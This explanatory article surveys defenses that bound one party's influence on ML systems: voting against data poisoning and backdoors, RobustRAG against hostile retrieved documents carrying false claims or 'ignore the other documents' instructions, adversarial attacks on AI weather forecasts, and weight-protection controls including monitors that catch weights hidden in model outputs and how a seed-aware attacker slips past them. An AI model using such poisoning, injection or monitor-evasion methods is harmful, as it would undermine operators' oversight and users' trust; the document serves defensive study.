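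The certificate also covers most backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it protects against attacks that need both poisoned training data and a trigger in the input, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. The certificate does not cover ordinary adversarial examples, which require no poisoned training data. Models trained on separate parts of a dataset can still learn the same faint features, so one altered picture might fool all 50 of them.

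### What voting costs in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the resulting loss of accuracy on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of training examples that can be added or removed with half of the test images still having a correct, certified answer.

| Pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
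|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the best result is about 25 percentage points below the 95% that ordinary training achieves. Adding models increases the number of votes an attacker must change, but it also makes each model less accurate and the votes less decisive. With 250 models, each learns from only about 200 pictures, and the vote survives fewer changes than with 50. With 1,000 models, the vote gets 44.5% of pictures right, so more than half cannot have a correct certificate.

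Accuracy falls much less if the developer trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures, and use labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 50 models trained this way reached 90.9% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test pictures stayed the same despite 25 false labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy was still 89.0%, and half of the predictions stayed the same despite 392 false labels. But the shared pictures have to be trustworthy, because a supplier who can alter them may influence every model at once. If all the models start from one pretrained network, that network has to be trustworthy for the same reason.

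To use the data more efficiently, the later paper *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several models in a fixed pattern. An attacker's example then reaches more models, but each model learns from more data, and the paper obtains stronger certificates. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, existing voting schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient learning method. The largest improvements might then come from models that learn more from fewer examples, rather than from better voting schemes.

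### Differential privacy as an influence bound

Differential privacy limits a supplier's effect on the probability of each result. Computer scientists developed it to stop people from learning about an individual by examining a system's output. A randomized rule f is ε-differentially private if

P(f(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(f(D′) is in S)

for every set of outputs S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one party's data. If one supplier can barely change the output, an observer can learn little about that supplier, and the supplier can do little harm.

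Suppose ε is 0.1 and a certain harmful output has a 1% probability when every supplier is honest. One hostile supplier can raise that probability to at most 1.105%, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. Ten hostile suppliers can raise it to at most about 2.7%. For 50, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. A large ε also weakens the limit on a single supplier. At an ε of 8, the formula would allow the probability to rise by a factor of almost 3,000.

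Developers can make the clipped average of 20 stations differentially private by adding random noise. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds noise with an average size of B/ε. B is 0.5 degrees here, so an ε of 0.1 requires noise that averages 5 degrees, enough to ruin the forecast. With 2,000 stations and the same ε, B falls to 0.005 degrees and the noise to 0.05 degrees. Differential privacy therefore requires much less noise when there are many suppliers and each contributes little.

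Many guarantees of this kind treat each training example as a separate party. They give much weaker protection against a supplier with 1,000 examples, because the limit on that supplier's effect is e^(1,000ε). To limit the effect of a whole supplier, a developer has to clip each supplier's total contribution before adding noise. The protection holds even if the attacker knows the method and the value of ε, provided the attacker can't predict the random draws.

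### Hostile participants in joint training

In federated learning, suppliers keep their data and send only updates to the model. Each hospital in a group, for example, calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its own patients' data, and a central server combines the proposed changes. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all.

Averaging the proposals lets any one participant control the result. If 20 hospitals take part and one wants the average change in some weight to be v, it sends 20v minus the sum of the other 19 proposals. It needs to know those proposals to get exactly v, but it can ruin the model without knowing them by sending a huge number.

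Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme proposals. For each weight, for example, the server can take the median of the proposals, or discard the three highest and three lowest and average the rest. If no more than three hospitals are hostile, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals.

These rules limit how much a participant can change in one step of training, but training a large model takes many thousands of steps. A hostile participant who shifts a weight by 0.001 in the same direction each time could move it by 10 over 10,000 steps. Honest proposals may pull the weight back, but the rule alone does not guarantee this. Voting among separate models avoids this problem because a supplier never affects more than one model, however long training lasts. The robust rules can also discard honest information.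 For example, a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual proposals, which the server cannot easily distinguish from an attack.

### Votes among retrieved documents

Many language models search for documents and use them to answer questions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the model reads all the documents together, one malicious document can determine the answer. It might contain a false claim, such as that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, or an instruction to ignore the other documents.

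*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which applies the voting idea to documents. The model answers the question separately from each document, or from small separate groups of documents, so a hostile page can spoil only its own group's answer. For multiple-choice questions, the system counts the answers as votes.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those above a threshold. The model then answers the question again using only these keywords, not the documents.

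Suppose the threshold is three and the attacker controls one document. Among the honest answers, "Everest" appears seven times, "Nepal" twice and "Fuji" never. The attacker can't push "Everest" below the threshold or raise "Fuji" above one, but can add a third "Nepal", so only "Nepal" is uncertain. To compute a certificate, the developer runs the last step with and without "Nepal" and checks that both answers are correct. With 15 such borderline keywords there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations, and beyond about that number the method issues no certificate.

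A second version chooses one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives when it reads each document separately. Each document can add at most 1 to any total, so a few malicious documents can't overturn a large enough lead. If the lead is small, the system can use the token that the model would choose without any documents.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, the defence, the documents and the question. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, their defence, RobustRAG, answered up to 71% of questions correctly without an attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly, so the defence did not reduce accuracy in this case. RobustRAG also had a certificate, or proof that the answer would survive an attack, for 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system had none. About a third of the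 questions therefore had a correct answer but no certificate. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

Most of the tests allowed one hostile document in ten. No method of this kind works when hostile documents outnumber the useful ones, and many questions have only a few useful documents. The system also has to run the model once for each group.

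Newer methods differ in how they compare documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) produces a separate answer from each document, checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and keeps the largest set that has none. It breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked search results. With 20 documents, finding the largest set means checking about a million sets. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three from eight retrieved texts and combines them. In its default test, one of the eight texts is hostile, so about 62% of randomly drawn groups contain only honest texts. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also proposes a certifiable method, based on geometric agreement between documents.

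Researchers disagree about whether to trust some sources more than others. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, a method that includes a source's authority in its search score. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rankings or dates because attackers can manipulate them.

These certificates cover a set number of hostile documents, but one person can publish many. If four of the ten search results come from sites with the same owner, a certificate against one hostile document doesn't protect against that owner. The system could group pages by owner before the model reads them, so that each owner gets one vote, but it is often hard to find out who owns a website.

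### Attacks on weather forecasts

Weather services get data from many suppliers. Satellites operated by several governments provide about 90% of it. In a step called data assimilation, each service combines new readings with its previous short-range forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere at every point on a grid. A forecasting model then predicts how that state will change.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google forecasting model, using a grid of 65,160 points with more than 5 million values. GenCast produces a forecast by removing random noise in about 40 steps, which makes the exact gradient impractical to compute. They approximated the process with two steps and searched for small changes to the grid's values that would alter the forecast two days later.

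They tried to create false forecasts of extreme weather in 100 of the world's largest cities. In the experiments, the attacker made tiny changes across the whole grid. On average, false extreme wind and heat required changes of about 0.08% of the normal error in a short-range forecast, and false extreme rain required less than 0.05%. In the abstract, they describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentage refers to the size of the changes, not the share of measurements changed.

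The largest changes the researchers allowed, 0.25%, raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 111 km/h over 12 hours, the temperature by 24.6°C and the rainfall by 221 mm. The attack could also hide real events. It removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan from a forecast for South Asia and moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

Imgrund and colleagues then assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knew the exact amount of natural noise. Even with this advantage, a statistical test detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain.

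The attack requires GenCast's weights, which are public, and Imgrund and colleagues concede that keeping a model unreleased would significantly hinder it. An attacker without the weights could query the model instead, but might need at least 1,000 queries, which would take 500 days if the weather service produces one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could also train a surrogate model on the service's published forecasts. This would be slow too, because the attacker can't choose the inputs, and the researchers didn't test how well it would work.

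The researchers altered the grid after assimilation, but a real attacker would have to alter satellite readings so that assimilation produced the right changes to the grid. They argue that their limit is conservative because about 100 satellites contribute data, so an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error. This estimates one satellite's share of the error but doesn't show that a single satellite could produce these exact changes. The attacker would also have to keep altering readings for as long as the service issued new forecasts.

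Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, went further and tried to make forecasts show a cyclone following a path they chose. They attacked GraphCast, another Google model, together with a separate program that finds cyclones in its forecasts. They altered two initial states of the atmosphere to steer a nine-and-a-half-day forecast. In tests on ten major storms, about 65% of the chosen paths appeared in the forecast, compared with 4% for an earlier method. A path counted if the forecast storm was close to it at half or more of its points.

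The attack was less effective when the false path was farther from the original. For Hurricane Zeta, it succeeded at an average distance of 240 km. At 480 km, the forecast storm followed only the beginning of the false path, and at 755 km the original storm vanished but no storm appeared on the false path. Removing a storm from a forecast may therefore be easier than moving it.

The cyclone attack was also easier to detect, perhaps because it allowed much larger changes, up to three standard deviations. A detector trained on ordinary data caught 30% of the altered inputs at a setting meant to accept 95% of ordinary ones. After the researchers adjusted it using examples of the attack, it caught 80%. At a setting meant to accept 99% of ordinary inputs, it caught none, with or without the adjustment.

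Deng and colleagues mention that French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport after unusual temperature spikes coincided with profitable bets on Polymarket, a betting site. The tampering remains a suspicion, but such an attack would need no knowledge of any model. If a bet depends on one sensor, whoever controls that sensor decides the result. Using the median reading from three independent sensors would prevent this.

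### Bounding an operator and its forecast

A weather service might limit the influence of each satellite so that none can move the estimated temperature at any point by more than, say, 0.1 degrees. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 satellites under US agencies, 14 under European ones and three under Chinese ones. Together, the US satellites could still move the estimate by 4.9 degrees, the European ones by 1.4 and the Chinese ones by 0.3. The limit therefore has to apply to everything that one party controls. Here that party is the operator, or possibly the government, if it can give orders to several agencies.

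Even a strict limit on each operator's data can still allow a large effect on the forecast, because small differences in the atmosphere grow over time. If a difference doubled every day, 0.01 degrees would become about 10 degrees after ten days. In general, if a model can magnify an input change by a factor of up to L, limiting the input change to B limits the output change only to L × B.

A weather service that tested its model only with random noise could miss this growth and conclude that small changes are harmless. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, note that random changes to the starting conditions barely affect the average forecast of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. But when they used the model's gradient to choose the changes, without limiting their size, its 24-hour forecast looked more like their target weather than like the actual weather.

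The limit therefore has to apply to the output. One way to do this is to make a separate forecast from each operator's data and take the median. With three operators, one hostile operator could not push the result outside the range of the other two forecasts. However, each forecast would lack most of the available data, and the one based on three satellites might be poor.

The service could instead make three forecasts that each leave out a different operator. A hostile operator would affect two of the three, so taking the median would not work, but the remaining forecast would be free of that operator's data. If the service warns whenever any forecast shows a storm, no single operator can hide a storm that the others' data would reveal. If it warns only when all three do, no single operator can invent one. It cannot have both guarantees, so it has to decide whether a missed storm or a false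 alarm is worse.

In either design, each forecast must also build on its own previous forecast, not a shared one. Assimilation uses the previous forecast, so if an operator is excluded only from today's data, its false readings from last week may still affect today's estimate.

A third possibility is for the service to make one forecast from sources it trusts completely and another from all sources, then publish the second, keeping it within, say, 3 degrees of the first. This limits the combined influence of all untrusted suppliers, however many there are. Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only trusted sources where safety is critical, although this makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. They also consider checking extreme forecasts against a traditional physics-based model, but this would not catch an attack that hides a storm, because the resulting forecast would not be extreme enough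 to be checked.

### False identities and collusion

Limiting each supplier to one vote does not help against someone who can pose as many suppliers. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Ten false identities are enough to overturn the 31–12 vote. The attack is very hard to carry out with satellites, which are expensive and visible, but easy with websites and online accounts.

Hiding which suppliers are assigned to which models would help little. An attacker who knows the assignment can create ten identities that are assigned to ten different models. If the assignment is secret and random, some identities may be assigned to the same model, where the extra ones don't influence another vote. With 50 models, though, the attacker needs only about 11 identities on average to reach ten of them.

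It is more effective to make extra identities harder to obtain or to treat doubtful ones as a single party. A developer could check suppliers' legal identities, require a deposit or assign all unverified suppliers to the same model. The unverified suppliers would then share one vote, whether there were ten of them or 10,000. The disadvantage is that honest newcomers have almost no influence until the developer has verified them.

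Collusion is a different problem because the suppliers are real. The certificates allow for it up to their stated limit, so a certificate that covers nine hostile suppliers still holds if those nine plan an attack together. But developers may underestimate how many suppliers could act together. Separate companies may have the same owner, obey the same government or use the same software, which an outsider could break into. An honest supplier whose systems have been hacked also counts as hostile. In 2014, for example, attackers broke into systems at the US weather agency NOAA and disrupted its satellite data.

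Suppliers can also work with people in other roles. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* describes how one attacker might poison training data so that another can extract private information from the finished model. A certificate that the model's labels cannot change does not cover this attack, because the second attacker doesn't need to change any labels.

### Dominant suppliers and lost information

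In many systems, one supplier provides most of the data. If a supplier provides 60% of the training examples but they are used to train only one of 50 models, the other 49 models share the remaining 40%, or about 0.8% each. Spreading the large supplier's data over ten models may make the system more accurate, but it also lets that supplier overturn a vote of 31 to 12 by changing ten votes. The US satellites are in a similar position, since they make up about three quarters of the 66 satellites that Imgrund and colleagues list for the three groups of operators.

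No design can remove this conflict entirely. Suppose only one station can detect whether a valley is freezing, so every other station sends the same reports either way. If the influence bound B is 0.5 degrees, the system's output can differ by at most 0.5 degrees between the two cases, so it cannot report a 10-degree drop that only this station has measured. A service can reduce the problem by adding a second and third station in the valley, which also makes a fault in one of them less harmful.

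How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on who supplies the data and how much harm could result. A company that trains a photo-sorting program on its own pictures would lose 25 points of accuracy for protection it hardly needs. A chatbot that reads pages written by strangers has more to gain. RobustRAG provided some protection on RealtimeQA without reducing accuracy. Limiting what each supplier can change also suits weather services, because their suppliers are few, hard to impersonate and sometimes have conflicting interests. However, Imgrund and colleagues note that no certifiably robust weather model is available yet.

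## Limiting what one person or machine can do to the weights

An engineer who can overwrite a model's weights can corrupt the model without supplying false training data. A company can guard against such people much as it guards against data suppliers, by designing its systems so that nobody can do much harm alone. A weather service can let one station move its forecast by half a degree, but the limit must be stricter for weights. Altering just one can ruin a model, so no person or machine should be able to change any weight alone.

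### From the end of training to an answer

Several people and machines handle the weights before the model answers a question.

| Step | Who could change the weights alone | Control that removes this power |
|---|---|---|
| A program writes the trained weights to a file | The engineer who runs the training | A second person approves the code and the run |
| The file waits in storage | A storage administrator | A digital signature, which stops matching if the file changes |
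| The company approves the file for use | Whoever holds the signing key | A key divided among several people, and a public log of releases |
| Servers load the file | Whoever copies the file to them | Each server checks the signature first |
| The weights stay in memory | An administrator, or another program on the machine | Repeated checks and reloading |
| A server computes an answer | Whoever controls that server | Copies on other machines, or recomputation |

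The controls themselves need the same protection. If one administrator can turn off the signature check on every server, it makes no difference how many people approved the file.

### Approval by two or more people

With multi-person approval, only a trusted program has permission to replace the weights, and it does so only after two or more people have approved the exact replacement file.

Suppose 100 engineers have access to the weights, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to sabotage the model. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 63%. If every change needs two people, a saboteur needs an accomplice, and the chance that at least two are willing is 26%. With 20 engineers, that chance falls to 1.7%. Requiring two people therefore works much better when few people have access. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed security experts about protecting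 weights. Some thought that a company must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

Approval by a second person adds protection only if that person checks the change. They can confirm that the file is the one the training run produced, that the run used approved code and data, and that the model passed its tests. But nobody can find a backdoor by reading a billion changed weights, as a programmer might by reading a ten-line code change.

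### Threshold signatures

To sign a file, its owner uses a secret key to compute a short number from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number against the file, but only someone with the secret key can produce the number. If one employee holds that key, they can sign an altered file.

A threshold signature requires any t of n key holders to take part. The scheme hides the key as the starting point of a line on a graph. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by a randomly chosen 3 at each step. Three holders receive the next three points, 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7, but one holder cannot, because lines through a single point can start anywhere. For larger t, the scheme uses a curve that takes t points to determine. Real schemes do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime, so that fewer than t holders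 learn nothing about the key. Each holder computes part of the signature separately, and the whole key never has to be on one machine.

Hostile holders might sign a bad file or refuse to sign a good one. If f of the n holders are hostile, the threshold t must be at least f + 1 so that they cannot sign a bad file by themselves, and n − f must be at least t so that the honest holders can sign a good file without them. So n must be at least 2f + 1. A company that wants to withstand two hostile holders therefore needs five holders and a threshold of three. The holders should compute the file's hash on separate computers, or one compromised machine could show all of them a harmless file and have them sign a different one.

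Unlike the weights, a signing key is easy to replace after a leak, though the company then has to sign its files again and make every server reject the old key.

### Signed files and public logs

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for signing models, which a group from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and released in April 2025. A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and a list of tokens. OpenSSF's format lists every file with its hash, a number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the file does, and uses one signature for the whole list. An attacker therefore can't combine this year's weights with last year's settings, even if both are genuine.

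To verify a model, a program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. It also has to check who signed the list. The altered GPT-J model that Mithril Security uploaded under a misspelled account name could have carried a valid signature from that account's owner. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the signer's expected identity as well as the signature.

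A public log makes secret releases harder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how Sigstore records signatures in a public log called Rekor. If a thief uses a stolen key, or a company signs a special version for one customer, anyone who checks the log can see the extra entry. A developer with secret weights can also use such a log, since a hash of the file doesn't reveal its contents. But customers of a closed model still can't tell whether the server has loaded the logged file.

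A valid signature shows who approved a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the file was safe when they approved it. Google (2025) notes that the guarantee assumes nobody had compromised the training infrastructure.

### Checks on weights in memory

A server usually checks the signature when it loads the file, and may then keep the weights in memory for weeks. Rowhammer attacks flip bits in the memory copy without changing the signed file, so the signature remains valid while the model gives wrong answers.

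The server can look for such changes by computing a checksum of the weights in memory at regular intervals. A graphics card that holds 80 gigabytes of weights and reads 2 terabytes a second can read them all in 0.04 seconds. A check every minute would therefore take less than 0.1% of the card's time, if the card can compute the checksum as fast as it reads the weights.

Adding up the weights detects accidental changes, but a careful attacker can keep the sum the same by raising one stored weight by 8 and lowering another by 8. A better checksum multiplies each stored weight by its own secret random number, adds the products, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If the prime is close to 2⁶⁴, an attacker who doesn't know the random numbers has less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of changing the weights without changing the checksum. The server can draw new random numbers whenever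 it reloads the weights.

If these checks run every minute, a model can give altered answers for up to a minute, and an attacker who can reverse a change before the next check may escape notice. An attacker with root access can read the secret numbers or make the checking program report success. In-memory checks therefore work better against another customer on a shared card than against an attacker who controls the whole machine.

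Reloading the weights every hour removes changes even if no check detected them. At 5 gigabytes a second, reloading 80 gigabytes takes 16 seconds, or about 0.4% of each hour. The server has to verify the file's signature each time, or it may load weights that someone altered in storage.

### Replicas on separate machines

A company can also run the same model on several machines and use the answer most of them give. If f machines are hostile, they can all give the same wrong answer, so the company needs f + 1 honest machines to outvote them, or 2f + 1 machines in total. Withstanding one hostile machine therefore takes three machines, and withstanding two takes five.

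If each of three machines independently has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that the attacker controls at least two is about 0.03%. Real machines are rarely independent. If all three share an administrator or a bug, an attacker who can take over one can probably take over the others.

This calculation holds only if the vote counter can be trusted. The customer's own computer can count the votes if it receives each machine's answer directly. The problem is harder when the machines have to agree among themselves, for example on which version of the weights to load. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that this task, known as Byzantine agreement, needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones if the messages are unsigned.

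Three machines aren't enough. If machine A sends B an instruction to load version 1 and sends C an instruction to load version 2, C will report to B that A sent "version 2". B then can't determine whether A sent conflicting instructions or C misreported what it received. With a fourth machine, D, the three receivers can exchange what A sent them. If A sent conflicting instructions, all three end up with the same set of reports and can apply the same rule to it. If D misreports, B and C each have two true reports and one false one.

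Signed messages would expose A, because B and C could show each other A's contradictory instructions. But signatures don't remove the need for 3f + 1 machines if the network can delay messages indefinitely. The f hostile machines may never reply, so the others must be able to act on n − f replies. The missing replies may instead be from honest machines that are slow, so up to f of the replies received may be hostile, leaving as few as n − 2f honest ones. The honest replies are certain to outnumber the hostile ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

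Three replicas cost about three times as much to run as one. A company could reserve them for important decisions, or use two machines and withhold any answer on which they disagree, since a disagreement can show that one machine is faulty but not which one.

#### Honest machines disagree

Even without an attacker, two machines with the same weights can give different answers, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a machine rounds each result to three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

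*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a model has run correctly, cites an experiment that gave a large language model the same input 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most likely token. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the model then continues from different text.

A vote on complete answers would therefore often fail. The machines could vote on each token and all continue from the winning one, but they would have to communicate for every token. Or the company could use identical hardware and software that always calculates in the same order. The answers would then match exactly, but the machines would also share every weakness of that hardware and software.

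Replicas protect against changes made after the weights are loaded. If they all load the same altered file, they will give the same wrong answer, so the company still needs approvals and signatures for the earlier steps. Separately trained models wouldn't share an altered file, but they would give different answers more often and cost more to train.

### Checking a server by recomputing its answers

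Recomputing a sample of answers takes less computation than running every question on three machines. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed such a check to limit theft of the weights (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). They assume that an attacker controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in the wording of the model's answers, as in the theft that Brown and colleagues modelled.

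A random number generator picks each token according to the model's probabilities. If the verifier knows the generator's starting value, called the seed, it can work out which token an honest server would have picked. The check has three stages:

1. A separate server records every question, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model.
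3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from the recomputed ones.

The verifier already has the full answer, so it can check all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Rinberg and colleagues say that processing text this way is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it.

Without a check, a server choosing among 32,000 tokens can hide up to 15 bits of data in each one. If the verifier accepts only two tokens at a given position, the choice can carry one bit, and if it accepts only one, the choice carries none. The researchers estimate that rounding leaves more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions. This limit applies to any method of hiding data, even if the attacker knows exactly how the check works.

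On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a public model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the data an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1% for this result, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer would produce up to five false positives on average at 1%, while only one in 20 such answers would produce any at 0.01%.

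The verifier can check a small share of the traffic. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. This requires that the attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check, choose the seeds, change the log or send data out another way. The verification server must also be uncompromised, so the company should have different people run the two servers. Otherwise, one administrator could compromise both.

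#### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues classify single tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous and leave it to each company to combine the results. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token. Across 250 answers, 98.4% to 100% of honest streams of traffic triggered it. Streams from an attacker who didn't know the seeds never did, because that attacker chose only fairly likely tokens, which the classification rule classed as suspicious at worst.

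Their replacement accumulates evidence over many answers. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a given kind of mismatch. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with the mismatch, and multiplies it by 0.8 after each answer without it. For honest traffic, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score isn't expected to grow. This guarantees that the chance of honest traffic ever bringing the score to 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If every answer contains the mismatch, the score passes 200 on the sixth answer.

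The actual test averages seven such scores and adjusts the factors as it runs. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in measuring the honest rates, as long as the questions, model and hardware stay similar to those the researchers used to set up the test. It detected the attacker without the seeds on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

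An attacker who knows the seeds can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied and honest machines might disagree about which to pick. The test caught this attacker every time on Qwen3-32B when it hid 0.026 bits per token, but never within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit cryptographic key would take only about 8,400, so the test protects small secrets much less than it protects weights.

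### Whether recomputation would reveal altered weights

Recomputation can also reveal some changes to the model itself, if the verifier has an unaltered copy. Using a similar check, Karvonen and colleagues needed at most 300 tokens to very reliably detect servers that had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes to the calculation, and they did not test bit flips or backdoors.

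Compression affects nearly every answer slightly, so evidence of it builds up quickly. A bit flip that ruins the model should be at least as easy to detect. A change that affects only one question is much harder to detect, because the altered model answers all the others normally. Suppose the altered model names John Adams as the first US president. A verifier that checked this answer would probably catch it, since the trusted copy would assign a much higher probability to "George Washington". But if one question in a million is about the first president and the verifier checks 1% of answers, it would check an altered answer only about once in every 100 million questions.

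If a company checks a random 1% of a model's answers, it has a 99% chance of missing a backdoor that the attacker uses only once. Checking every answer before sending it would close this gap, but would cost more and delay the answers. A company could do this for a few high-risk uses, such as approving software updates.

*DiFR* also describes a faster check that compares compressed versions of the model's internal numbers and detects 4-bit compression of the model from only two tokens. This check works well against a provider who wants to save money, because producing the right numbers requires running the full model. But a saboteur who controls the server can run the correct model to produce the numbers and then send a different answer.

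Cryptographic proofs could show that a server used the right weights without anyone having to trust the server. In one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a proof for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2,646 seconds per token, or about 15 days for a 500-token answer.

### Promises and independent checks

RAND defines five security levels for weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL3 is the first level that covers threats from insiders. It calls for approval by several people, regular comparison of systems with a known good configuration, and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

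The levels concern theft of the weights, and RAND's report does not cover protecting them from alteration. Many of the same controls help with both, but a company could reach SL3 without ever checking the weights in memory for changes. RAND also describes the levels as guidance, not as a standard a company can certify it meets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to design knowledge, which it says an employee can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation.

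NIST's 2024 guidance on secure generative AI development recommends protecting weights with hashes, digital signatures and multi-party authorization, but it is voluntary. California's SB 53 leaves the choice of controls to developers. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to its weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Outsiders cannot inspect those systems to confirm this.

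Model signing is easier to check. NVIDIA says it signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and anyone who downloads one can verify the signature. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Verifying a signature confirms that the file is the one the publisher signed, but doesn't show how many people had to approve it.

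The evidence for recomputation comes from experiments on public models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using attacks the researchers wrote themselves. The 2026 test usefully corrects the 2025 rule, but it isn't fully independent, because Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers. Rinberg et al. thank a colleague for lessons from using the scheme in practice, but they give no results.

### Stolen weights

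None of these controls restrict a thief who runs a stolen copy on their own computers. An influence bound limits how far one party can change the answers the owner's model gives, but the thief doesn't need to change them. They can remove the stolen model's safety training, turn off all monitoring and use the model for whatever they like. According to RAND, besides the weights, a thief needs only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

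Protection against alteration can make theft easier, because every replica and verification server needs its own copy of the weights. If each machine has a 1% chance of leaking them, three machines have a chance of about 3%, although voting among the three lowers the chance of an altered answer to 0.03%. A company can reduce the risk of theft by letting the verification server send out only whether each answer passed. It can also divide the key that encrypts the stored weights among several people, as it does with the signing key, so that no one person can decrypt the stored file.
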